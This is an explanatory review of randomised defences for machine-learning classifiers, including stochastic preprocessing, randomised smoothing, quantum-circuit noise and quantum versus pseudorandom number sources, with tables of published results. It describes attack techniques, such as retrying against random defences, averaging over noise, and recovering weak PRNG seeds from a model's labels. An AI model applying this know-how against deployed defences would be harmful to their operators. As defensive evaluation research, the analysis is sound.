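Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether averaging was necessary. They took five defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging many gradients at each step, and attacked them again using one gradient per step. With smaller or more steps where necessary, the attacks still succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. Against random resizing, 200 gradient calculations worked as well as the earlier attack's 30,000.

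This works because the steps of an ordinary attack already average over the draws. In the example above, a single draw gives the right direction for a pixel 63% of the time. Over 100 small steps, the pixel moves about 63 times in the right direction and 37 in the wrong one, for a net gain of 26 steps. Averaging several draws at each step becomes useful when the noise is stronger. Against Gaussian noise with a width of 0.5, a targeted attack (one that aims for a particular wrong label) succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 single-draw steps and 40.3% with 100 steps of ten draws each. Both versions used 1,000 draws in total, and the noise still stopped each of them more than half the time.

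Strong randomness has a different problem. A model that has never seen the random transformations makes too many mistakes to be useful, so designers train it on transformed images until it learns to ignore the transformations. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because a model that gives the same answer whatever the random draw is no better protected than one with no randomness.

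They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. One class clusters around +1 and the other around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier simply looks at the sign. The defence adds a random number whose average is 1, which shifts all the inputs to the right. If this number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker may move an input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

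| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Randomness added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Randomness added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where randomness helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier adapts and vanishes with the majority vote. They prove that this trade-off is strict in their example. The middle column shows that randomness never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The apparent gain in the last column arises because the noisy classifier has fewer correct answers to lose.

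The same thing happened with real images. Gao and colleagues tested an Imagenette classifier with up to six of BaRT's transformations, before and after training it on transformed images. The training raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of width 0.3 or more, targeted attacks hardly ever worked before this training and were much more effective after it. These results don't contradict the guarantee for randomised smoothing, which gets stronger when the base classifier handles noise well.

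### Trying the same input again

An attacker who can retry may need only a perturbation that works occasionally. If each attempt involves a new random draw and succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 5% and N = 50, this is 92%. The formula assumes independent draws, so it holds exactly for an ideal quantum generator.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a random defence the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. For example, if two defences both have 95% robust accuracy against some attack, a deterministic one always fails on the same 5% of images, while a random one might fail on every image 5% of the time. After one attempt per image, they do equally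 well. After 50 attempts per image, the attacker has beaten the random defence at least once on 92% of the images, but the deterministic one still on only 5%. Lucas and colleagues prove that, with repeated attempts on the same input, the random version can never do better on average than a version with one fixed draw.

Tramèr and colleagues had already found a model with this weakness. It uses random samples to estimate how well each possible label explains an image, and it misclassified even unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. Anyone could fool it by submitting an ordinary image often enough. Taking more samples per image would solve the problem but make the model slower.

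Voting helps for the same reason. If 30% of an image's noisy copies get a particular wrong label, that label will almost never win a vote over 100 copies, but at 45% it will win about one time in seven. So the danger is confined to images with close votes. Lucas and colleagues measured this for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping them into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, the version with new noise each time became less accurate than the version with fixed noise as the number of attempts grew.

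Defenders can object that an attack hasn't really succeeded if it causes only a single chance error. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that the average of a randomised classifier's outputs is a deterministic classifier, and argues that a fair test should target this average. Both attackers and defenders often estimate it from only 10 to 30 draws, so some apparent successes may be due to chance. Testing the average is reasonable for a system that averages enough draws before it answers, but it doesn't help a content filter that makes one draw per upload and lets the user try again.

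### What remains when the noise is fixed

If unpredictability protects a model, fixing its random numbers should make the model easier to attack. Lucas and colleagues tested this with PGD on three defences, using CIFAR-10 images. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once the vote included at least five copies. Fixing the noise removes the mathematical guarantee, but an attacker who knew the noise gained almost nothing in these tests. For a second defence, which adds noise and then moves the image towards what its model scores as typical, the two versions were almost equally robust.

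The third defence, DiffPure, uses diffusion purification. As in diffusion-based smoothing, a diffusion model cleans a noisy copy of the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Randomness did matter here, as robust accuracy fell from 88% with new noise each time to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained, but a loss of 21 percentage points is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion that deterministic versions are no less robust.

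When DiffPure alternated between two fixed noise patterns, its robust accuracy was 83%, and with three patterns it matched the original. A defence that cycles through three patterns in a fixed order is completely predictable, so unpredictability cannot explain the rise from 67% to 88%, and a quantum source would not have helped. Perhaps the changing noise interfered with the attack, in which case a better attack would lower the score.

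Even the 88% is only an upper limit. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that DiffPure's robustness is hard to establish because the defence is complex and needs a lot of computation. BaRT went unbroken for three years partly because it was so complicated.

Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also publish a deterministic version for testing. One benefit is that researchers can then check for gradient masking by brute force. They pick between one and six directions in which to change an image, try a grid of points along those directions, and see whether PGD finds the same weaknesses. Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the method on a deterministic defence already known to mask its gradients. One run of PGD found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid search found 95%. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92%. This comparison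 would be less clear with a random model, because a point on the grid might fool it on one attempt and not on the next.

### Attackers who see only the answers

Randomness does seem to hinder black-box attackers, who have to learn about a model by querying it. Many of their attacks submit two almost identical inputs and compare the scores to find the direction of the gradient. Noise can hide the difference between the scores. Suppose a small change to an image alters the score by 0.01, while random noise shifts each score by about 0.1. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the attacker needs about 800 queries for each version of the image, or 1,600 in total instead of two. A full attack may require thousands of these comparisons.

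Tramèr and colleagues report that ME-Net withstood two well-known query-based attacks, and add that both generally do poorly against randomised defences. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites earlier work in which randomisation was the most common reason for attacks without gradients to fail, and singles out BaRT for black-box testing for that reason. In one run of AutoAttack against their tuned defence, Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as fooled if the model misclassified it even once. Accuracy was 78.0% after three gradient-based attacks, and adding the query-based Square attack lowered it only to 77.3%. Square was tried only on images that had survived the first three attacks, so the 0.7-point drop understates what it could have done alone. The same defence's accuracy fell to 6.3% under the white-box attack.

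Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations hinder attackers who know little about them and can make few queries. In conference slides, Gao writes that such defences "still make black-box attacks harder", but calls them "not promising" overall. An attacker with enough queries can average out the noise. Gao and colleagues also point to methods for inferring a model's transformations from its answers. The attacker can then reproduce the transformations and average over them on a local copy. The defender can prevent this only by changing the set of possible transformations over time.

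A transfer attack searches for adversarial inputs on a substitute model, where the target's noise cannot disturb the search. Transfer attacks are less reliable, however, and according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time. Noise may therefore be worth having for a service that keeps its model secret and limits each user's queries. The size of the noise determines how many queries the attacker needs, so ordinary pseudorandom noise would require as many as quantum noise of the same size.

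## Does circuit noise change which inputs fool a quantum classifier?

A quantum classifier chooses a label by counting results over many shots, which averages out randomness in the same way as an attacker who averages over random draws. Noise that varies from shot to shot therefore affects the label only through the label probabilities, and it can block an attack only by changing which label is most probable. The uniform depolarising noise that Du and colleagues study never changes which label is most probable. Uneven noise and noise during training can, and several groups have tested whether they help.

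### Uniform noise keeps every label

Du and colleagues use a lemma to show that depolarising noise keeps the top label. The lemma also works in reverse, so for every p below 1, the noisy circuit's top label is also the noiseless circuit's top label.

They do not apply this result to attacks, but it holds for every input, including altered images. An image that fools the noiseless classifier must therefore also fool the noisy one, and vice versa. With exact probabilities, the two classifiers have the same adversarial examples at every perturbation budget and the same robust accuracy against the best possible attack.

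This is consistent with their theorem. As they note in their proof, a label that is safe in the noisy circuit is also safe in the noiseless one. An operator could calculate the scores for p = 0.9, apply the theorem, and then run the circuit without noise, and the guarantee would still hold.

For the iris flower from their simulation, half the gap between the noiseless scores gives a safe trace distance of 0.0892, with or without noise. The noise-based theorem guarantees less. Solved for the distance, its condition for two labels is

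τ < p/(2(1 − p)) · (√(ỹ(top)/ỹ(runner-up)) − 1)

| Noise p | Noisy scores | Safe distance from the theorem | Safe distance from trace distance alone | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.589 and 0.411 | none | 0.0892 | 165 |
| 0.1 | 0.580 and 0.420 | 0.010 | 0.0892 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 0.545 and 0.455 | 0.047 | 0.0892 | 675 |
| 0.9 | 0.509 and 0.491 | 0.081 | 0.0892 | 17,000 |

The theorem's distance grows with p because the proof overestimates the attacker's effect by less, not because the flower becomes harder to attack. The proof bounds the ratio by which an attacker can change a score, and it calculates that bound at the lowest score the noise allows, which is p/2. At p = 0.1 this minimum is 0.05, far below the flower's actual scores, so the proof allows for a much larger change than an attacker could cause. At p = 0.9 the minimum is 0.45, and most of the overestimate is gone.

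Noise increases the number of shots needed to label the unaltered flower correctly 99% of the time, and the last column gives the approximate number.

### What the argument leaves out

With few shots, the noisy classifier's label depends partly on chance. Chance can give an attacked input the correct label, as it may have done in Du and colleagues' test with 300 shots, but it can also cause errors on clean inputs. At p = 0.8, the unaltered iris flower has a noisy score of 51.8%, and 300 shots would give it the wrong label about 27% of the time. Without noise, that would happen about once in 1,200 attempts. In Du and colleagues' results, the classifier with p = 0.8 was slightly less accurate than the one with p = 0.5 at a small attack budget.

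Hardware noise is rarely uniform. In amplitude damping, for example, a qubit in state 1 tends to decay to 0. Suppose this happens to 10% of the ones before measurement. An input that scored 0.55 for label 1 now scores 0.495, so its label changes to 0. Attackers will find it harder to move inputs from 0 to 1 and easier to move them from 1 to 0. The noise has changed which inputs fool the classifier, but only by raising the threshold for label 1 from 0.5 to about 0.56 on the noiseless score, which a programmer could do in one line of code.

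Even depolarising noise can weaken some parts of a classifier's score more than others. Du and colleagues' model randomises the whole set of qubits at once, but many simulations apply noise to each qubit separately, which damages correlations between qubits more than the state of any single qubit. Suppose the gap between two scores is −0.04, made up of +0.10 from a single qubit and −0.14 from a correlation between two qubits. If the noise multiplies the one-qubit part by 0.6 and the two-qubit part by 0.6², or 0.36, the gap becomes about +0.01 and the label changes.

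In Filardo's formula, noise on each qubit shrinks the whole signal by a single factor. The proof assumes that entangling gates never change how many qubits each part of the signal involves, but the CNOT gates in the simulated circuit can turn a one-qubit part into a two-qubit part. The single factor is therefore an approximation, and so is the conclusion that noise never changes the direction of an attack that uses only the gradient's sign.

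The lemma compares one trained circuit with and without noise. If the circuit is trained with noise, the optimiser will settle on different angles, and the resulting circuit may have different adversarial examples. But the lemma also applies to that circuit, so switching off uniform noise after training would leave all its labels unchanged. Any protection gained in training would therefore not depend on noise in the finished device.

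### Noise added after training

Winderl and colleagues added depolarising noise while attacking classifiers that had been trained without noise. They used seven tasks: the iris data, two medical datasets (diabetes and breast cancer), handwritten digits in two, four and ten classes, and two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The circuits had 2 to 80 layers.

They found no useful gain. On the iris and medical data, noise tended to help at large attack budgets, but usually only once accuracy was already near or below 50%. For two handwritten digits there was no significant improvement, and for four or ten there was none at all. The results for the CIFAR-10 images were:

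| Noise p | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at a budget of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 49% |

The test set contained 200 images, so the apparent gain at p = 0.1 is four images, but without an attack the noise made the classifier get seven fewer images right. The attacker changed 576 numbers that summarise the edges in each picture rather than the pixels, so the limit on those changes isn't comparable to the usual pixel limit for CIFAR-10.

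At p = 0.5 and above, the classifier was probably giving nearly every image the same label. An attack can't change the output of a classifier that always gives the same label, and such a classifier is right about half the time when two labels are equally common. This may also explain why noise seemed to help on other tasks at large attack budgets. Once an attack has pushed a two-label classifier's accuracy well below 50%, a classifier that ignores its input does better.

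The loss of clean accuracy is surprising because uniform noise should have left it at 82.5% in a simulation that used exact probabilities. The noise must have been uneven, or so strong that rounding errors determined the label. Either could happen if p describes a single application of noise and the noise is applied many times. Winderl and colleagues do not explicitly say whether p describes each application or the whole circuit. Their formula for the certified distance requires the combined noise of the whole circuit, but their results do not fit that interpretation.

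For the two-digit task, the reported average certified distance is 0.024 at p = 0.1 and 0.0015 at p = 0.5. Solving the paper's formula for the gap between the two scores gives typical values of about 0.35 and 0.003. If the noise had acted only once, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 would have reduced the gap by a factor of less than three, but it fell by a factor of more than a hundred. The noise therefore seems to have acted several times, with strength p each time.

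The paper's highest noise setting, p = 0.9, is also odd because it is above 0.75, the point at which a qubit becomes completely random under its single-qubit definition. At 0.9, the noise shrinks the signal to a fifth of its size and reverses it.

Winderl and colleagues present the falling certified distances as evidence against the theorem of Du and colleagues, but this evidence is weak if they used the wrong p in the formula. If p is the combined noise level and the noise is uniform, the certified distance for a given circuit always rises with p. But the measured accuracies don't depend on the formula, and they still show no useful protection.

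Adversarial training did not significantly improve these classifiers either, and adding noise to it did not help with the two-digit task. Perhaps the circuits were too limited for any defence to work well. Their accuracy on clean images was only 80% for ten digits, while another circuit design had already reached 90%.

### Noise during training and in use

Filardo trained a simulated four-qubit classifier with noise and kept the noise on afterwards. The noise acted on every qubit after every layer, with a strength of 0.4 in Du and colleagues' definition. The classifier sorts records of network connections into normal traffic and attacks. The records came from the public NSL-KDD dataset, with 490 for training and 210 for testing, and each record's 41 features were condensed into four numbers.

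The main comparison averages seven training runs with different random seeds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if noise had no effect.

| Test | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.1% | 91.8% | 0.067 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 69.0% | 79.9% | 0.052 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.4% | 79.0% | 0.044 |
| PGD, 20 steps, ℓ2 budget | 59.8% | 68.8% | 0.073 |

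Noise helped against all three attacks, but the evidence is modest. Only one p-value is below 0.05, and it would not pass the limit of about 0.017 set by a standard correction for three tests. Results also varied widely between runs. Under 20-step PGD, two of the seven noiseless classifiers fell below 50%, one of them to 20%, while none of the noisy ones did. The run that fell to 20% could account for about half of the difference between the averages. Noise may therefore mainly prevent occasional bad training runs, which a developer could also do by training several classifiers and discarding the weak ones.

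The attacks were reasonably strong. The simulation calculated exact gradients, so random fluctuations could not obscure which way to change the input. Filardo notes that on real hardware, where the result of each shot is random, an attacker should also average over the noise, and leaves that test for future work.

Filardo attributes the improvement to training, because noise during use leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged. He infers that noisy training produced a flatter decision boundary, which is harder to attack. This is plausible, but it relies on the approximate formula with a single shrinking factor.

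A direct test would compare four versions of the classifier, with noise only in training, only in use, in both, and in neither. Filardo compared only the last two. Winderl and colleagues tested noise only in use and found no useful gain, as expected if this explanation is correct, but they used different data and circuits.

Filardo's classifier compares its measurement result with a threshold learned in training. Noise pulls every result towards the same middle value, so adding or removing it after training can move results across the threshold even if their order stays the same. Anyone running the missing comparison would have to readjust the threshold each time, or they would mistake a badly placed threshold for a loss of robustness.

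Another of Filardo's experiments suggests that physical noise may not be essential to the training effect. Over thirty seeds, depolarising noise narrowed the average gap between training and test accuracy from 5.2 to 4.2 percentage points. Randomly switching off individual gates during training narrowed it to 4.1, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Switching off gates needs only ordinary random numbers, and only during training. But this experiment measured overfitting, and Filardo did not test whether switching off gates also protects against attacks.

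The second dataset, UNSW-NB15, also contains network traffic. Here Filardo compared the quantum classifiers with small ordinary neural networks, using three training runs for each and white-box attacks with exact gradients on all of them:

| Classifier | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 20 steps, ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum, no noise | 87.2% | 40.9% | 31.8% |
| Quantum, with noise | 79.3% | 45.2% | 38.7% |
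| Ordinary network | 87.8% | 55.3% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary network with Gaussian noise | 86.9% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Ordinary network with adversarial training | 82.0% | 70.6% | 67.0% |

The quantum classifier gained about four percentage points under the main attack and lost about eight on clean data. The gain may not be real, because there were only three runs and the standard deviation between them under that attack was 16 to 20 points. An ordinary network without any defence was more robust than either quantum classifier. Adding Gaussian noise improved the ordinary network by two points, and adversarial training improved it by 15. Filardo says the results show no quantum advantage.

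### A benchmark on 20 superconducting qubits

The most prominent hardware evidence comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*. They ran classifiers on 20 qubits of a 72-qubit chip whose two-qubit gates had an error rate of about 2%. One classifier distinguished handwritten Qs from Ts, and the other two kinds of quantum state. With ordinary training, the letter classifier reached 96% accuracy on test images.

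Zhang and colleagues attacked it using gradients measured on the chip itself. For each pixel, they ran the circuit with the corresponding rotation angle shifted forwards and then backwards, and compared the results. This is slow, and noise obscures the smaller gradients. They therefore averaged the gradients of 20 images and kept the 15% of pixels that mattered most, which accounted for about 90% of the total gradient. They then used a version of FGSM to attack only those pixels.

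The robustness score is the average of 1/(1 + e^S) over 200 images. The sensitivity S is the change in the log-odds of the label, ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)), divided by the strength of the attack, where p₁ is the probability of one of the two labels. A classifier that did not respond to the attack would score 0.5.

With ordinary training, the letter classifier scored 0.0089. Adversarial training raised this to 0.330 but lowered accuracy on clean images to 88%. For the quantum states, it raised the score from 0.105 to 0.339 with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report that the letter classifier with ordinary training scored more than 64 times as high as a classical network of similar size. They attribute the difference to the chip's noise, which weakens the gradients.

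The factor of 64 exaggerates the difference, because the score falls almost exponentially as sensitivity rises. If all the images were equally sensitive, a score of 0.0089 would mean an S of about 4.7 and a score 64 times lower would mean about 8.9, so the classical network would have been roughly twice as sensitive as the quantum one. The two also received images of different sizes, 15 by 15 pixels for the quantum classifier and 9 by 9 for the classical one.

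A larger problem is that noise can lower a classifier's sensitivity without increasing the perturbation needed to fool it. Suppose a noiseless classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and an attack of strength 0.1 is just enough to bring it down to 50%. Noise that halves the signal lowers the starting probability to 70% and, by Zhang and colleagues' formula, cuts the initial sensitivity by almost 80%. But an attack of strength 0.1 is still just enough to bring the probability down to 50%.

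The paper models the chip's noise as uniform depolarising noise on the output qubit. Under that model, the noise leaves every label unchanged, so the weaker gradients the paper describes cannot add protection against an attacker with accurate gradients. The real chip's noise may differ from this model, in which case the model does not explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to rule out another explanation, that the classical network was too small. They simulated three-qubit circuits without noise and compared them with classical networks at ten sizes, from about 160 to 1,600 parameters. Each type scored higher at five of the sizes, which is good evidence that quantum circuits are not inherently more robust by this measure.

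These results are weak evidence that noise makes quantum classifiers harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues contrast the noiseless scores, which averaged about 0.08 for the quantum circuits, with the 0.33 they measured on the chip. But the chip reached 0.33 only after adversarial training. With ordinary training it scored 0.0089, lower than any of the noiseless simulations. A classical network with 167 parameters scored 0.075 in the simulations, but one of the same size scored at most 0.00014 in the comparison with the chip. Because these networks are classical, something other than quantum noise must have changed their scores by a factor of about 500.

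The attack only partly accounted for gradient masking. It dropped the pixels with the smallest gradients, which were mostly noise, but the remaining gradients still came from the noisy chip. Zhang and colleagues describe the noise as "a form of gradient masking" and caution that it makes the circuit less responsive to all changes in the input, including legitimate ones. They do not report a black-box attack, a transfer attack, or one that explicitly averages over the noise. Razavi-Far and colleagues write that averaging the loss over several noise samples at each step can partly restore an attack's success against quantum models with injected noise, though the extent varies with the circuit and the type of noise.

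A transfer attack would be an especially useful test of whether the noise only hides the gradient. An ordinary computer can simulate twenty noiseless qubits, so an attacker who knew the circuit could calculate gradients without noise, use them to make adversarial images, and try those images on the chip. If the noise only hides the gradient, the images should work about as well on the chip as in the simulation.

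Zhang and colleagues offer one reason to think their attack was already close to optimal. For ten images, they compared the change in the output qubit when the label flipped with the smallest change that theory allows. The two differed by only about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack therefore moved the output qubit almost directly to the decision boundary, but it may still have changed the image more than necessary, because an attack that made much larger changes to the pixels could move the qubit along the same path.

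### Training on images from random circuits

In *Quantum Patches*, Tran, Luong and colleagues (2026) pass small patches of each training image through a four-qubit circuit of randomly chosen gates. This produces four distorted versions of the image, and a quantum classifier trains on them together with the original. The researchers hope the distortions resemble adversarial perturbations closely enough to work like adversarial training, without tying the model to one kind of attack.

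They define attack success as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. Each of these tasks has two classes, and the attack budget is 0.1:

| Images | Accuracy without attack, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0 and 1 | 100% → 88% | 22% → 25.38% |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 48% → 45% | 89.8% → 68.45% |
| CINIC-10, cats and dogs | 57% → 47% | 94.23% → 78.68% |

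The large improvement on CIFAR-10 means little because the classifier could not tell cats from dogs. Its accuracy without an attack was below 50%, and the new training lowered it slightly. A program that called every picture a cat would be right about half the time with or without an attack, so its attack success by this definition would be about 50%, well below 68.45%. The method reduced clean accuracy and made attacks slightly more successful on the digits, the one task the classifier had learned. Tran and colleagues suggest that the method works better on images with more features, but the results are equally consistent with the classifier having learned very little from those images.

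They also compared their method with a classifier retrained on perturbed images. After 50 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on how fast the output can change was 0.571 for their method and 0.711 for the retrained classifier. As with the sensitivity score on the superconducting chip, an output that changes more slowly does not imply a larger distance to the decision boundary. They do not report attack success for this comparison.

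The study has no control with pseudorandom noise. A suitable control would train the same classifier on the same number of images, distorted by random classical filters or ordinary pseudorandom noise. Without it, we can't tell whether the random quantum circuits contributed anything that other distortions would not. Tran and colleagues simulated all their circuits on graphics cards, so ordinary software produced all the "quantum" images.

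## Do quantum random numbers defend better than pseudorandom ones?

Tran and colleagues did not run a control with pseudorandom numbers. Such a control is just as important for ordinary models that only take their random numbers from a quantum device. If the attacker has no access to the source, a cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) should protect a model as well as a quantum random number generator (QRNG).

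### Why a secure PRNG should be enough

The argument is a reduction, the usual form of proof in cryptography. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time when a defence uses truly random numbers, and 60% of the time when it uses a secure PRNG. Anyone could then find out where an unknown string of bits came from:

1. Run the defended model on an image with a known label, and take all its random draws from the unknown string.
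2. Let the attacker attack it.
3. Check that the change is within the perturbation budget and that the model gets the label wrong.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times with fresh stretches of the string, and count the successes.

A truly random string would give about 500 successes and a pseudorandom one about 600, with a typical error of 16. Someone who guessed "pseudorandom" whenever the count exceeded 550 would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. But a pseudorandom generator is secure only if no feasible computation can tell its output from true randomness, and this test is feasible whenever the attack is. So either the generator is not secure or no such attack exists.

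In general, if q is the attack's success rate, then

|q(PRNG) − q(true randomness)| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest advantage that any test with the same total computation can have in telling the two sources apart. By the estimate of Barker and colleagues, an attacker who performs 2¹⁰⁰ computations against a generator with 256 bits of security has an advantage of about 2⁻¹⁵⁶. A success rate of 50% could therefore rise by roughly 10⁻⁴⁷.

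The bound also covers adaptive attackers who submit many queries and learn from the answers, because the person running the test can answer those queries with the same model. It holds even if the attacker sees all the earlier draws. But the bound does not show that the defence works. If an attack that averages over the draws reduces a defence's robust accuracy to zero with quantum numbers, it will do the same with pseudorandom ones.

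The argument holds only if the seed is secret, unpredictable and fresh. A server that restarts with an old seed repeats its old draws, and if an operator copies a running virtual machine, the original and the copy may make the same draws. The seed has to come from a physical source, but 256 unpredictable bits are enough, and ordinary electronics can supply them.

The attacker's computing power must also be limited, since someone with unlimited power could try every seed. Even then, we are assuming that the output is hard to tell from randomness. Nobody has proved that secure PRNGs exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. People trust generators based on the cipher AES because decades of attempts to break AES have failed.

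### An attacker with a quantum computer

A quantum computer can search for a seed faster than an ordinary computer can. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, so finding a 256-bit seed would take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. *Quantum Computing for Cybersecurity Professionals* gives this textbook count and notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) requires AES-256, but no larger key, for its most sensitive systems.

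At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 10²² years. Splitting the seeds among several machines divides the time only by the square root of the number of machines, so a billion quantum computers would still need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, argues that even AES-128 is safe against quantum computers, and that people who think Grover's algorithm halves security misunderstand what it can do.

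Standards bodies take a similar view. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) is draft guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The copy circulated by NAESB, an energy standards board, lists deterministic random bit generators (NIST's name for secure PRNGs) among the standards that are significantly less vulnerable to known quantum attacks than public-key cryptography.

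### Did any result in 2026 weaken the standard generators?

AI systems began to find new attacks on cryptographic algorithms in 2026, so the assumption behind secure PRNGs should be re-examined. The result closest to a standard generator is an attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, which Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July. It covers seven of the ten rounds in which AES-128 scrambles its input. It is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Anthropic states that the attack affects no system in use.

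The cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thinks the failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. Aumasson expects ciphers like AES to hold because their designers remove the mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit. Public-key schemes need such structure to work. Aumasson also thinks that counter mode, the standard way to turn AES into a stream of random-looking bits, is secure.

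Meta's researchers used AI to study AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds. IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado* reports that they found a test that distinguishes the output from a random sequence after four rounds. The best published test had worked for only two. The reduction would turn a successful attack on a defence into this kind of test. The four-round test needs only 65,536 encryptions, but it assumes that the attacker can choose an input that users normally control. The full ten rounds withstood all 17 strategies that Meta tried.

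At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, described in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack attracted more attention than any other result, but it has little bearing on random numbers because it would require an impossibly large quantum computer, and the standard generators use ciphers and hash functions instead of lattices.

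Two days later, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not name the systems. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning was not about the lattice result, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

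An unpublished attack on a standard generator is therefore possible, but the public evidence suggests that none exists. No attack on full AES is publicly known, and Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts agreed that there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. According to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, the NSA's memorandum from that week still lists AES-256 and the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA-512.

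A future break of a pseudorandom generator would also do less harm to a defended model than to encrypted messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes spies who store encrypted data today in the hope of reading it later. This tactic doesn't work against a randomised defence, because its random draws have to stay unpredictable only until the attacker has submitted the input. The operator can switch to another generator as soon as a weakness becomes known.

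### Machine-learning software often uses weaker generators

Supporters of QRNGs can answer that real systems often do not use a secure PRNG. Machine-learning programs need so many random numbers that developers favour fast generators, and researchers fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiments. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, note that attackers have long exploited poor randomness and call for stricter tests for safety- and security-critical machine learning.

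Java's standard generator becomes predictable after two consecutive 32-bit outputs. Its state is a 48-bit number. At each step it multiplies this number by a published constant, adds 11 and keeps the last 48 bits. A 32-bit output is the top 32 bits of the state, so anyone who sees one output is missing only 16 bits. They can try all 65,536 possibilities, keep the one that gives the correct next output, and calculate every number after that. The Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard random module uses, has a much larger state, but 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs reveal all of it.

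An attacker usually sees a model's labels and not its raw random numbers, but can still work out those numbers if the seed is guessable. Suppose a defender uses a hidden pseudorandom coin flip to choose between two classifiers for each image. An attacker who has a copy of both submits images on which they disagree, and each label reveals one flip. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each flip rules out about half of those that remain. After 40 flips, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in 256. An ordinary computer can run the whole search within hours. The attacker then knows every later flip, and the defence is no better than a single classifier whose identity is public.

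A secure PRNG with a secret 256-bit seed prevents this as well as a QRNG does. The seed must be secret because a secure PRNG seeded with 42 is just as easy to search. Developers can keep the fixed seed for research and have the deployed system get a secret seed from its operating system.

In practice, a weak generator harms some defences more than others. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, fixing the noise hardly affected randomised smoothing but clearly weakened DiffPure.

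For some defences, a secure PRNG is also the more practical choice. A vote over 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture takes about 480 million random bits, at 32 bits per number. A QRNG delivering 500 megabits per second would need about one second to supply them, whereas Cohen and colleagues' whole prediction took 0.15 seconds. For a certificate based on 100,000 copies, the QRNG would need 16 minutes, while Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds. The operator would probably have to use the QRNG to seed a PRNG, and the defence would then depend on the same computational assumption as before.

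A PRNG also makes incidents easier to investigate, because an operator who stores the seed can reproduce the exact noise used for a suspicious prediction. A QRNG has no seed, so the operator would have to store the noise itself, about 60 megabytes for each ImageNet prediction.

### Experiments that compare the two sources

In *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators*, Bird, Ekárt and Faria (2019) trained 25 neural networks per task with starting weights from a PRNG and 25 with starting weights from measurements of a qubit. They also built 100 decision trees with each kind of random number, using the numbers to choose which features to consider at each split. They measured accuracy on ordinary data and did not attack any of the models.

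| Task | Best run, PRNG | Best run, quantum | Average, PRNG | Average, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accents, network | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.73% | 98.8% |
| Brainwaves, network | 65.35% | 68.17% | 63.84% | 66.45% |
| MNIST digits, network | 98.64% | 98.64% | not given | not given |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, network | 74.43% | 75.35% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
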